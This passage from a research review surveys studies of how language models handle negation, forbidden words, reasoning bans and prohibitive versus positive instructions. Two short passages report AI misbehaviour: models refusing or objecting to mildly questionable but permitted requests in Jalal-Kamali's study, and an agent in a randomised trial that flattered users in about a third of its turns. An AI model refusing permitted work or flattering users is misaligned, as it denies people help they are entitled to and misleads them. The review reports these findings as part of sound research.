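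A small training experiment suggests one reason why the jump might come late. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2, an older model, on sentences that ended by calling something good or bad, and varied the share of endings that contained "not". After one pass through the data, they found inverse scaling when 0.01% of the endings were negated, U-shaped scaling at 0.1% and positive scaling at 1%. They argue that training reduces the average error, so a model learns the common affirmative sentences first and the rare negated ones later. On this account, models learn "not" slowly because it is uncommon in their training data, and more negated text would make the jump come earlier.

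### The trend turns upward

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the contest's tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, including NeQA, performance fell and then rose with model size, and on one it improved steadily.

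The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent on three of the tasks. In the rows marked "worked example", the prompt also includes one solved problem with its reasoning written out, and the model then reasons before it answers.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Plain | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| NeQA | Worked example | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
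| Memo Trap | Plain | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | Worked example | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Plain | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Worked example | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, the recovery is modest. McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM still did worse on NeQA and Memo Trap than the smallest, and 40% on a two-option test is below chance. Including the reasoning in the solved example makes a more striking difference. When the largest model saw the same example without the reasoning, it scored 62% on NeQA but only 0.2% on Pattern Match Suppression, so the example alone helped little on the second task. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models have learned an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question without its "not", and that only larger models can ignore it and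 do the real task. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account of NeQA.

### Current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues ran the largest recent test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing benchmarks of factual recall, logical reasoning and questions about images. Each pair contains an original prompt, such as "What is the capital of India?", and a version with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". If a model answered the original correctly, they checked whether its answer changed when the negation was added. Another language model did the grading, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of the sampled decisions about whether an answer had changed.

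Models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. The table shows how often they changed it.

| Model | Originals answered correctly (%) | Answer changed under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2 | 52.9 |
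| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 |

Within Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, the larger models were better at negation, the reverse of inverse scaling. The rate at which they changed their answers rose with each increase in size on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, it fell at 12 billion parameters before recovering. However, the models were scored on different sets of questions, because Yoon and colleagues scored each model only on those it had answered correctly, and the 27-billion model had answered more questions correctly. It may have been less sure of the additional questions, and changing an answer is easier in such cases. But this probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Even if the largest model had changed its answer on every additional question and matched the smallest on the rest, its rate would have been only about 56%.

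Size is not the only factor. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 are similar in size but 24 points apart, though Llama's average excludes the two image benchmarks because it reads only text. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered more of the original questions than any Gemma model but changed their answers less often than the largest Gemma model. Yoon and colleagues give no reasoning settings for these two commercial models, so it is unclear whether the models reasoned before answering. The PaLM results suggest that reasoning first could make a large difference.

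When models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city in place of a capital. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though how much more varied between models. Similarly, Rana's experiments with forbidden words found more violations where the word's default probability was higher. In both cases the "not" has to overcome what the model would otherwise have said. Yoon and colleagues' study of the network's internals supports this reading, since the changes that negation caused were still present in the failures, but weaker.

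### Are the questions too strange?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question has countless right answers and no obvious purpose, so a sensible reader might take the "not" for a typing error and reply "Madrid", which the test would count as a failure. In 2022, Jang and colleagues similarly conjectured that large models treat a negation as a grammatical error. Yoon and colleagues filtered their questions for grammar and clarity, but told the filtering model to ignore whether a question sounded natural. The effect of confidence also fits this objection, because a reader who is sure of the answer has more reason to suspect an error in the question.

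Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, show that the wording of a negation can greatly affect accuracy. They gave 29 models a statement such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion followed, such as "Savir is probably at the party". Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" and others "Is it not correct that". The logic and the expected answer were the same, but average accuracy was 52% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% on those with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

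Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a rhetorical question that invites agreement. A fluent speaker of English would often answer "yes" to it, so Sonnet may have understood the idiom and lost marks for doing so. This could also create a false impression of inverse scaling. Among the four sizes of Gemma 4, the two larger models scored 14% and 37% on the "not" wording, while the two smaller scored 57% and 42%. On the "incorrect" and "invalid" wording, the larger models were well ahead, with 78% and 92% against 68% and 46%. The small models' scores mean less than they seem to, because the smallest answered "No" to most questions whatever they said. But anyone who tested only the "not" wording would have concluded that larger models reason worse about negation. (Hasan and colleagues mostly switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results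 describe quick answers.)

The objection is weaker against NeQA. A choice between "dog" and "pigeon" makes it fairly clear that the "not" is intended, and the human checkers had no trouble with it. The objection also does not easily explain Yoon and colleagues' finding that each model tended to give the same few answers to negated questions. A model's stock reply to any question about what is not a capital might be "Paris", for example. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was the stock reply. A reader who took the "not" for a slip would have no reason to do so more often for Paris than for Madrid. But stock replies may also be answers in which a model is unusually confident, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

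Some of the repetition in Yoon and colleagues' results therefore probably comes from a reasonable reading of a strange question, but probably not all of it does. A request such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be a better test, because it has nearly the same right answers and somebody might make it.

### Misreading a "not" and breaking a ban

Even a perfect test of negated questions would not measure whether a model obeys prohibitions. If the question is "What is not the capital of Spain?", "Madrid" is a false answer. But if a user asks a model to name the capital of Spain without using the word "Madrid", the forbidden answer is true, and everything else in the prompt supports it. A model could answer negated questions very well and still be poor at obeying prohibitions, since Rana's measurements suggested that a model can register a ban and still break it.

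Models can also disobey a prohibition because they misread it, and a count of violations doesn't separate these cases from those where the model registered the prohibition and broke it anyway. Hasan and colleagues cite Elkins and Chun's (2026) audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation and every time when it used a compound one. A model might have lost track of the "not", or it might have favoured the action whatever the instruction said. Asking it about the same action without the prohibition would help distinguish these explanations.

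## Experiments that forbid a word, a topic or a habit

Rana's experiment on forbidden words used 2,500 short questions, each with one natural answer. They included idioms with the last word missing ("Spill the ___"), questions about facts or everyday knowledge, and surreal sentences. A question qualified only if another language model, which had not seen the intended word, gave that word as its best answer. Every prompt asked for exactly one English word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each question 16 times with the intended word forbidden, producing 40,000 answers.

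### How the default predicts violations

Rana calculated the default probability, P0, by adding up the chances that the answer begins with each spelling v of the word:

P0 = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v).

The second factor means that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer breaks the prohibition:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

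For a word with a default probability of 0.9, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 2.48 = −0.47, and σ(−0.47) is about 0.39, so the model should write the forbidden word in about 39% of its answers. The table compares the curve's value at the middle of each range with the violations that Rana observed.

| Default probability | Questions | Observed violations (%) | Curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
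| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9 | 38.6 |

The curve fits reasonably well, and part of the gap in the last row exists because many of those questions have default probabilities close to 1, where the curve reaches 45%. But the curve only describes averages, and questions with the same default probability differed widely in how often the model broke the prohibition.

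The prohibition held more than half the time even when the model was almost certain to write the word by default. It helped much less with words the model was unlikely to write. Rana reports the average change in the word's probability separately for questions where the model's most probable answer obeyed the prohibition and questions where it did not. Across both groups combined, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points where the default probability was 0.8 or more, and raised it by just under one point where the default was below 0.2. In that lower range, it lowered the probability slightly for 942 questions and raised it by an average of 41 points for the other 62.

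Overall, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures (about 170) and 13% of successes (about 240). When the probability rose, the model broke the prohibition 41% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but in most failures the instruction didn't raise the word's probability. In 40% of all failures, it lowered the probability by more than ten points and the model still wrote the word. In the remaining third, it changed the probability little.

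These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment. The first version had several errors, including a measure of default probability that counted overlapping spellings and prompts that lacked the model's chat formatting. It also described signs of failure without checking how often they appeared in successes. One of those signs, more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it can't explain why the model fails.

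Even in the corrected experiment, some of the rise in violations may reflect a conflict between obeying the prohibition and answering correctly, rather than difficulty with restraint. Words with a high default probability often have no good substitute. "The chemical symbol for gold is ___" has only one correct one-word answer, so a model that obeys has to write something false or odd. A model free to answer in a full sentence could describe the thing instead.

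### Forbidding a topic, then changing the subject

Mann and colleagues measured the probability that nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b, gave to a forbidden word when other text came between the prohibition and the reply. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text stayed on the topic without using the word, consisted of grammatical filler, or repeated earlier text.

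They report a rebound, in which prohibiting a word makes it more likely. The rebound was strongest with distracting text on the same topic, weaker with filler and weakest with repetition. Gpt-oss-20b showed little or no rebound, although it was one of the two largest models.

The measure behind these results makes them hard to interpret. For distracting text of length ℓ, it is

rebound(ℓ) = log₂ p(word after text of length ℓ) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts).

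A value of 1 means that the word is twice as probable as it is after the longest texts. But a word that has just appeared is usually more probable than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, as Niu and colleagues' work on copying would suggest, so "Do mention the word" might well produce a rebound too. Mann and colleagues also ran prompts without the prohibition, but those prompts lacked the word as well as the "not". A better control would name the word without forbidding it. At least five of the nine models also had no training in following instructions, so for them "do not mention" was just more text to continue.

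### Telling a model, blocking words and weakening concepts

In the game of Taboo, a model has more room to comply because it can describe a word in many ways. *Don't Say It!* used 194 Italian cards, each with a target word and a list of forbidden clues. Using a word with the same root also counted as a violation. The paper compared a written prohibition with two methods that don't rely on the model following instructions.

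One method sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, either from the start or after the model writes a forbidden word. In the second case, the software goes back to before that word and samples again. The other method finds a direction associated with each forbidden word and pushes the model's residual stream away from it, with no prohibition in the prompt.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that kept to the rules.

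| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 34.0 | 24.7 | between 24.7 and 34.0 |
| Written prohibition | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Tokens blocked from the start | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Tokens blocked after a violation | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Altered internal vectors | about 56 | not tested | not tested |

Gemma's 98.5% therefore came from blocking tokens, but the written prohibition alone achieved 91.2%, even though the prompt named every forbidden word. The instruction had a much stronger effect than any priming caused by naming the words.

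Blocking words doesn't guarantee success, because their probability shifts to other words, which may also be wrong. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which the prompt had not forbidden.

Reasoning before answering seems to help a great deal. With the written prohibition, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.2% without reasoning and 97.4% with it. However, only the reasoning condition used a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In common software this includes tokens in the prompt, so the penalty could have suppressed the forbidden words directly. With reasoning on, the model never wrote a forbidden word exactly as listed and failed only by using related forms, which is the pattern such a penalty would produce. Reasoning may still account for most of the gain, but the experiment can't separate its effect from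 that of the penalty.

Models can also obey the rules and still describe the target poorly. People guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions written under a prohibition, 31% of those from altered vectors and 38% of those written with blocked tokens, compared with 85% to 95% of descriptions by other people. People also broke the strict rule about related forms in 18% of the 39 descriptions they gave spontaneously, compared with one in 40 when they had time to plan.

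### Telling a model not to reason

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before the answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested whether six models could stop doing this. The six settings were

- thinking mode on
- thinking mode off
- thinking mode off, with an instruction to think step by step
- thinking mode off, with an instruction not to explain beyond a very short lead-in
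- thinking mode off, with the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning"
- thinking mode off, with the reply already begun as "The answer is" (tested on four models)

With thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed visible reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions, which were mathematics problems. The prompt for that setting contained no instruction against reasoning in the reply, so the figure is closer to a measure of how often the model reasons by default than to a violation rate. The strict instruction is the actual prohibition, though it is also partly a requirement because it specifies what to do.

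The table shows the percentage of replies with visible reasoning, pooled over the models. The last column is the odds of visible reasoning without the instruction divided by the odds with it.

| Question type | Thinking off (%) | Strict instruction added (%) | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15 | 0.12 | 45 times |
| Multiple choice | 45.57 | 5.39 | 15 times |
| Open-ended | 99.69 | 62.00 | 197 times |

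The most violations remained on open-ended questions, even though the instruction changed the odds of a violation most there. The odds ratios are rough because they pool different models and questions, but they suggest that models kept reasoning on these questions because their default of reasoning was so strong, not because they ignored the instruction. The measurements look sound, since five human annotators agreed with the grading model 98.8% of the time on whether a reply contained reasoning.

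On open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the average share of replies containing only an answer from near zero to roughly 40% across the five models whose thinking mode can be fully disabled. Average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

Forbidding a model to write out intermediate steps doesn't test restraint alone, because obeying makes the model more likely to answer incorrectly. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before it answers. A model that keeps writing steps may be able to stop but continue because much of its training has rewarded correct answers over following such an instruction. A ban on bullet points doesn't create this conflict, because the same content fits in paragraphs.

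Other results in the study suggest that models write out their working partly because they need it. When Lei and colleagues began the reply for the model, its first answer was correct on only 33% of open-ended questions, down from 84%. They also rewrote one set of questions in three forms for Qwen3-32B, with thinking off and no instruction against reasoning. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it only had to check a proposed answer, 10.5% of the time with multiple choice and never when it had to produce the answer itself. Lei and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with open-ended questions requiring more computation, which would mean that much of what they call inertia is useful reasoning.

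### Deliberate disobedience

Some models break a prohibition because they object to it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models mildly questionable requests and instructed them to leave values out of their reasoning. The share of replies that followed this instruction ranged from 65% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 96% for Qwen3.7-Max. Opus did not fully comply in 35 replies. In 17 of these it completed the task while openly objecting to the instruction, and in 8 it refused. GPT-5 objected in 5 replies and refused in 16. A simple count of violations would treat these objections and refusals as failures of inhibition.

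In the same experiment, the instruction easily overcame one strong habit. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B refused or worked its values into the reply on 94 of 100 requests. With it, the model never openly resisted. The models that graded the replies agreed well on which ones resisted but often disagreed about whether suppression was complete or partial, so the other figures are less certain.

### Instructions that contradict training

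*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of habits. Its 1,012 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, go against conventions that the researchers identified in the example replies developers use for fine-tuning. The instructions fall into eight types. Some forbid something, such as comments in code, and others require something, such as a deliberately wrong answer. One type involves unusual formatting, such as advice on several points with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

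The table gives scores out of 100 on three of the types in English, for some of the 2025 models in the study.

| Model | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

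Leaving out comments was far easier than giving a wrong answer for GPT-4.1 and the non-thinking Qwen3, though it should have been harder if prohibitions were the main source of difficulty. Across all the models tested, scores ranged from 62 to 86 for code without comments and from 14 to 94 for wrong answers. The thinking version of Qwen3 did much better than the non-thinking version on formatting and wrong answers, but slightly worse on comments.

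These scores show that a requirement can be as hard to follow as a prohibition when it contradicts what a model usually does. They can't settle the question, because *Inverse IFEval* does not measure how strong each habit is. It also uses different grading models for different types of instruction, which makes comparisons between columns less reliable.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found something similar in an agent that guided people's reflections in a randomised trial. The agent was instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or validated the user in about a third of its turns. It challenged the user in only about 1% of turns, whether or not its instructions asked for this. Vague instructions here failed both to limit praise and to prompt challenges. The agent responded much more to rules that someone could check by counting, such as limits on length.

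### Does positive wording help?

Common advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a way of governing agents, recommends positive wording where possible and cites research on how people comply with rules. The evidence on copying makes the advice plausible for models too, but few experiments compare positive and negative wordings of the same rule.

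Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of these comparisons in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short tasks and changed only the wording of a single rule, so every version accepted exactly the same replies. One such rule set the number of words. The table gives average compliance for 11 models, where N is the required number.

| Wording | Compliance (%) |
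|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |

The plain positive wording and two negative ones do well. All three contain the phrase "exactly N words", which the three that do worse lack. Stating the target clearly may therefore matter more than whether the sentence is negative. A further test on nine models supports this. The standard positive version achieved 54.9%, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is also positive, achieved only 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table.

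The gap was larger for a rule that a certain keyword must appear exactly once. Average compliance across six models was 77.4% with positive wording, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". With "avoid", the share of replies that left out the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9% (this comparison includes a seventh model). The models were suppressing a word they were supposed to use, which is the opposite of what priming would predict. For a rule about producing data in JSON, a strict format, the order reversed, with 13.1% compliance for positive wording and 20.6% for "avoid".

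*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with coding agents. The researchers added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. The positive version required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. The negative version began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

| Model | Positive wording (%) | Negative wording (%) |
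|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The difference is very large for Sonnet but not statistically significant for Opus. But Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each kind, so the particular wording could be responsible. Other positive versions also did much worse than the best one on Sonnet. Adding a reason reduced compliance to 49.4%, and starting with "If you add or modify a Python function" reduced it to 35.6%.

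Both studies give fairly strong evidence that wording matters and that a direct positive instruction is usually a good choice. They are weaker evidence about restraint, because the negative versions still require the model to do something. For example, "Never change a function without adding a comment" requires the model to add a comment when it changes a function, rather than to give up a habit.

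When a model plays a person with a particular attitude to risk, that attitude can affect its answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found that telling the model where the attitude applied, and what to do elsewhere, contained this influence in more cases than only prohibiting it. The more successful instruction was worded positively and also supplied an alternative, so either feature could explain the improvement. On one forced-choice task, it still failed in two of the five relevant cases.

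*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a similar case with software that drafts bids. Told not to use a certain adjective, the model used it 11 times, then 18, then 29 in successive attempts. Rewording the prohibition never worked, but changing what the instruction asked for worked at once. These results come from one deployment without a control, so the increase might have happened anyway.

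*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to point the other way. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of 18 rules for fixing bugs and removed them one at a time. Counting only changes of more than five percentage points, the three rules whose removal reduced success were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal increased it were all requirements. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the agent's success rate by 20 points, or about seven of the 35 tasks. The pattern disappears at a threshold of ten points, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. The experiment also measured task success rather than obedience, so a requirement such as "follow code style" could have done harm because the agent obeyed it.

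## Direct comparisons of requirements and prohibitions

Gamage's experiment is the most direct evidence for the claim that prohibitions fail where requirements hold, because the models had to follow both kinds of rule in the same replies. The experiment included 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model helped a software team find out why a web application had lost its connection to a cache. At the second turn, it read a policy file with three formatting requirements and five formatting prohibitions. The user then made a few specific requests and, if the trial needed more turns, sent generic prompts to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked that summary against every rule.

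Gamage ran some trials with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools added to the model's context, about 10,000 tokens, and others without them. In the trials without them, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models keep following requirements over a long conversation but stop following prohibitions.

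### One prohibition accounts for most of the decline

Gamage recorded results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models. For the other eight, the paper gives the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule, so leaving out a required incident number counts the same as using a prohibited bullet point. GPT-4o-mini, for example, broke at least one rule in every trial, but this result doesn't show whether it broke requirements, prohibitions or both.

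The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25, without the added material. The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed every rule in all of these trials, and with the added material it used bullet points only twice.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
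| End with the tag "AUDIT-OK" | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also used more code blocks as the conversation went on, but compliance with the bans on "however" and the first person never fell below 90% in any model at any depth.

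The models followed the requirements less reliably than the headline result suggests. Qwen ended its replies with the tag in only 23% to 47% of trials, depending on the depth, breaking this requirement far more often than four of the five prohibitions. At turn 5, Nemotron obeyed every prohibition more often than any requirement. Gamage writes that all models followed the "STATUS:" and incident-number rules at least 93% of the time at all depths, but the paper's tables list Nemotron's compliance with the incident-number rule as 37%.

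On average across all the rules of each type and all six depths, Mistral obeyed requirements 99% of the time and prohibitions 82%. Contrary to the headline result, the other two models obeyed prohibitions more often than requirements (91% versus 84% for Nemotron, and 85% versus 79% for Qwen). Gamage reports a statistical test in which prohibitions failed significantly more often in all three models. The test may have counted trials in which any rule of a given type failed, which would put prohibitions at a disadvantage because there were five of them and only three requirements.

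Whether a prohibition failed seems to depend more on the strength of the habit it prohibited than on the type of rule. The final request was for a full timeline, with specific details from logs and configuration files. A model would naturally put a timeline in bullet points and quote a log in a code block, but it can easily write an incident report without "however" or "I". Gamage could have tested this explanation by running the same conversations without the policy file, but did not.

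Default probability can't explain everything in the table, though. Qwen always wrote "STATUS:" but usually left out "AUDIT-OK", even though no model would write either unprompted. Where a required string has to appear may also matter.

The rule about bullet points is also not purely a prohibition, although its short name suggests that it is. The policy file said "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", which offered an alternative and probably encouraged the models to write lists. The checking program counted any line that began with a dash or an asterisk followed by a space, so a numbered list with a few dashes under one item would fail.

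### Why violations increase during a conversation

Mistral broke the ban more often at turn 25 than at turn 5, which a strong habit alone does not explain. Gamage argues that because the policy file stays at turn 2 while the conversation grows, the rules get a shrinking share of the model's attention, until a prohibition has too little influence to override the habit.

The problem with this explanation is that it should also apply to requirements. If a rule loses its influence, the model should return to its default, which is not to write "STATUS:". But when there was no added material, Mistral and Qwen wrote it in every reply at every depth. Something besides the policy file must have helped them follow the requirement.

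The models' own earlier replies could have provided that support. Niu and colleagues found that models readily copy from their context, and each reply that begins with "STATUS:" adds an example to copy. A reply without bullet points contains no such string, but one reply that breaks the rule leaves bullet points in the context for every later turn. If this explanation is right, the requirement becomes easier to follow as the conversation goes on and the prohibition becomes harder.

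Copying may be part of the explanation, as Gamage accepts, even though requirements were not reliable from turn 5. Gamage argues that copying would have made them reliable from that turn, but this seems mistaken because examples accumulate over a conversation, so a requirement may start out unreliable and then improve. Nemotron's results follow this pattern, with the incident number rising from 37% at turn 5 to 83% at turn 10 and 100% at turn 25. Copying could also explain why Qwen never recovered on the closing tag, since a model that leaves the tag out of its first replies then has examples without it to copy. The tag is text in the reply just like the other two strings, although Gamage suggests that it is different because it leaves no visible trace.

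The trials with added material don't settle the matter either. If context length alone weakened the rules, irrelevant text should do as much harm as the cloud-computing tools. Gamage tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with slightly longer descriptions of monitoring tools. These accounted for 38% of the increase in failures in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so content apparently mattered more than length. Across the whole experiment, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the number of turns did not. But many of the longest contexts contained the cloud-computing tools, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length and content.

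Gamage proposes a useful experiment in which the researcher writes a model's earlier replies so that they all obey the rules, then tests the model late in the conversation. A fuller version would vary the length of the conversation and the content of the earlier replies separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the conversation | If the rule loses attention | If the model copies its earlier replies |
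|---|---|---|
| Make it longer, with no bullet points in any earlier reply | More bullet points | Little change |
| Keep the length, but put bullet points into earlier replies | Little change | More bullet points |
| Keep the length, but delete "STATUS:" from earlier replies | Little change | "STATUS:" appears less often |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes. Repeating it without the policy file would also show whether the habit itself grows stronger over a conversation. Restating the rules partway through would be another useful test, since Gamage recommends this as a remedy but the experiment did not test it.

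### Rule-by-rule scores in other tests

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested single replies and found nearly the opposite of Gamage's result. The study took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and added a second task to each. Without the second task, three models followed between 86% and 89% of the instructions. The table shows how compliance with some of these instructions changed, in percentage points, when the second task was a school mathematics problem.

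| Instruction | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Write a given number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write the reply as JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Write everything in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Performance fell most on the requirements and barely changed on the prohibitions. This general pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because each figure comes from only six prompts, which Mittal ran three times each, so 17 points is about three replies out of 18.

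Mittal suggests that models keep to a prohibition because it applies at every token, whereas they must produce a closing phrase after writing hundreds of tokens about something else. This fits Gamage's experiment, in which Qwen had trouble with the tag at the end of its replies. It also reverses the argument that each token is another chance to fail, since it treats each token as an occasion for the rule to take effect. The two ideas are compatible if the chance of a lapse at each token is small enough.

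The result for commas is hard to explain by default probability alone. Models use commas in nearly every paragraph, so the ban opposes a very strong habit, yet the models followed it 100% of the time or close to it. One possible reason is that the rule was in the same message as the task, with no earlier replies to copy from. Developers may also have trained their models on similar instructions, because IFEval has been public since 2023, and such training could make a ban easy to follow even when it opposes a strong habit.

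Mittal also tried putting the rule under a heading in capitals and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. This seems to support the idea that rules fail when models pay less attention to them, but the new version also left out the original writing task. With one mathematics problem, the average reply fell from 624 tokens to 317, so the models had less to write before the closing phrase and fewer other demands to meet.

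*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of the two types of rule, tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 programming tasks and scored 256 rules separately. Agents failed 23.8% of the time on rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of the time on rules that forbade an action or set a maximum. Over three-quarters of all failures were failures to do something required, mainly because the tasks contained more than three times as many chances to break rules of that type.

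Huang and colleagues also labelled each rule by whether it opposed the models' usual behaviour, judging this where possible from runs in which nine models did the task without the rule. One rule that opposed usual behaviour banned writing an extra documentation file, and two agents wrote one anyway. All 12 models did worse on rules of this kind, scoring on average 5.8 points lower than on the full set of rules. These rules supplied just over half of the scores in the full set, so the gap between them and the other rules is about 12 points. That is about four times the gap between requirements and prohibitions, where models did slightly better on prohibitions.

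The study does not report scores by type and default together, the comparison that would matter most here. If many of the prohibitions were against things an agent would rarely do anyway, such as revealing a password, they could have a lower failure rate even if restraint were harder. The labels are also imperfect, because fewer than half of the scores on rules that opposed a default used labels from the runs without the rule.

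The scoring is also a problem, because a language model helped to decide 87% of the results, and when Huang and colleagues replaced it with another model for a sample of 116, the two agreed on only 62%. The effect of defaults still appears among the rules that only a program checked, where the tested models scored 13 points lower on the rules that opposed a default than on all the rules in that group. No such check supports the three-point difference between requirements and prohibitions, so it is best to treat the two types as about equally hard in this test.

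### When disagreement counts as permission

*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), the audit that Hasan and colleagues cite, has the most dramatic figures on prohibitions. It tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that used either "should" or "should not", such as "he should rob the store" or "he should not rob the store". Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the robbery. By this measure, four open models endorsed the actions in the dilemmas 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% when it used "should not".

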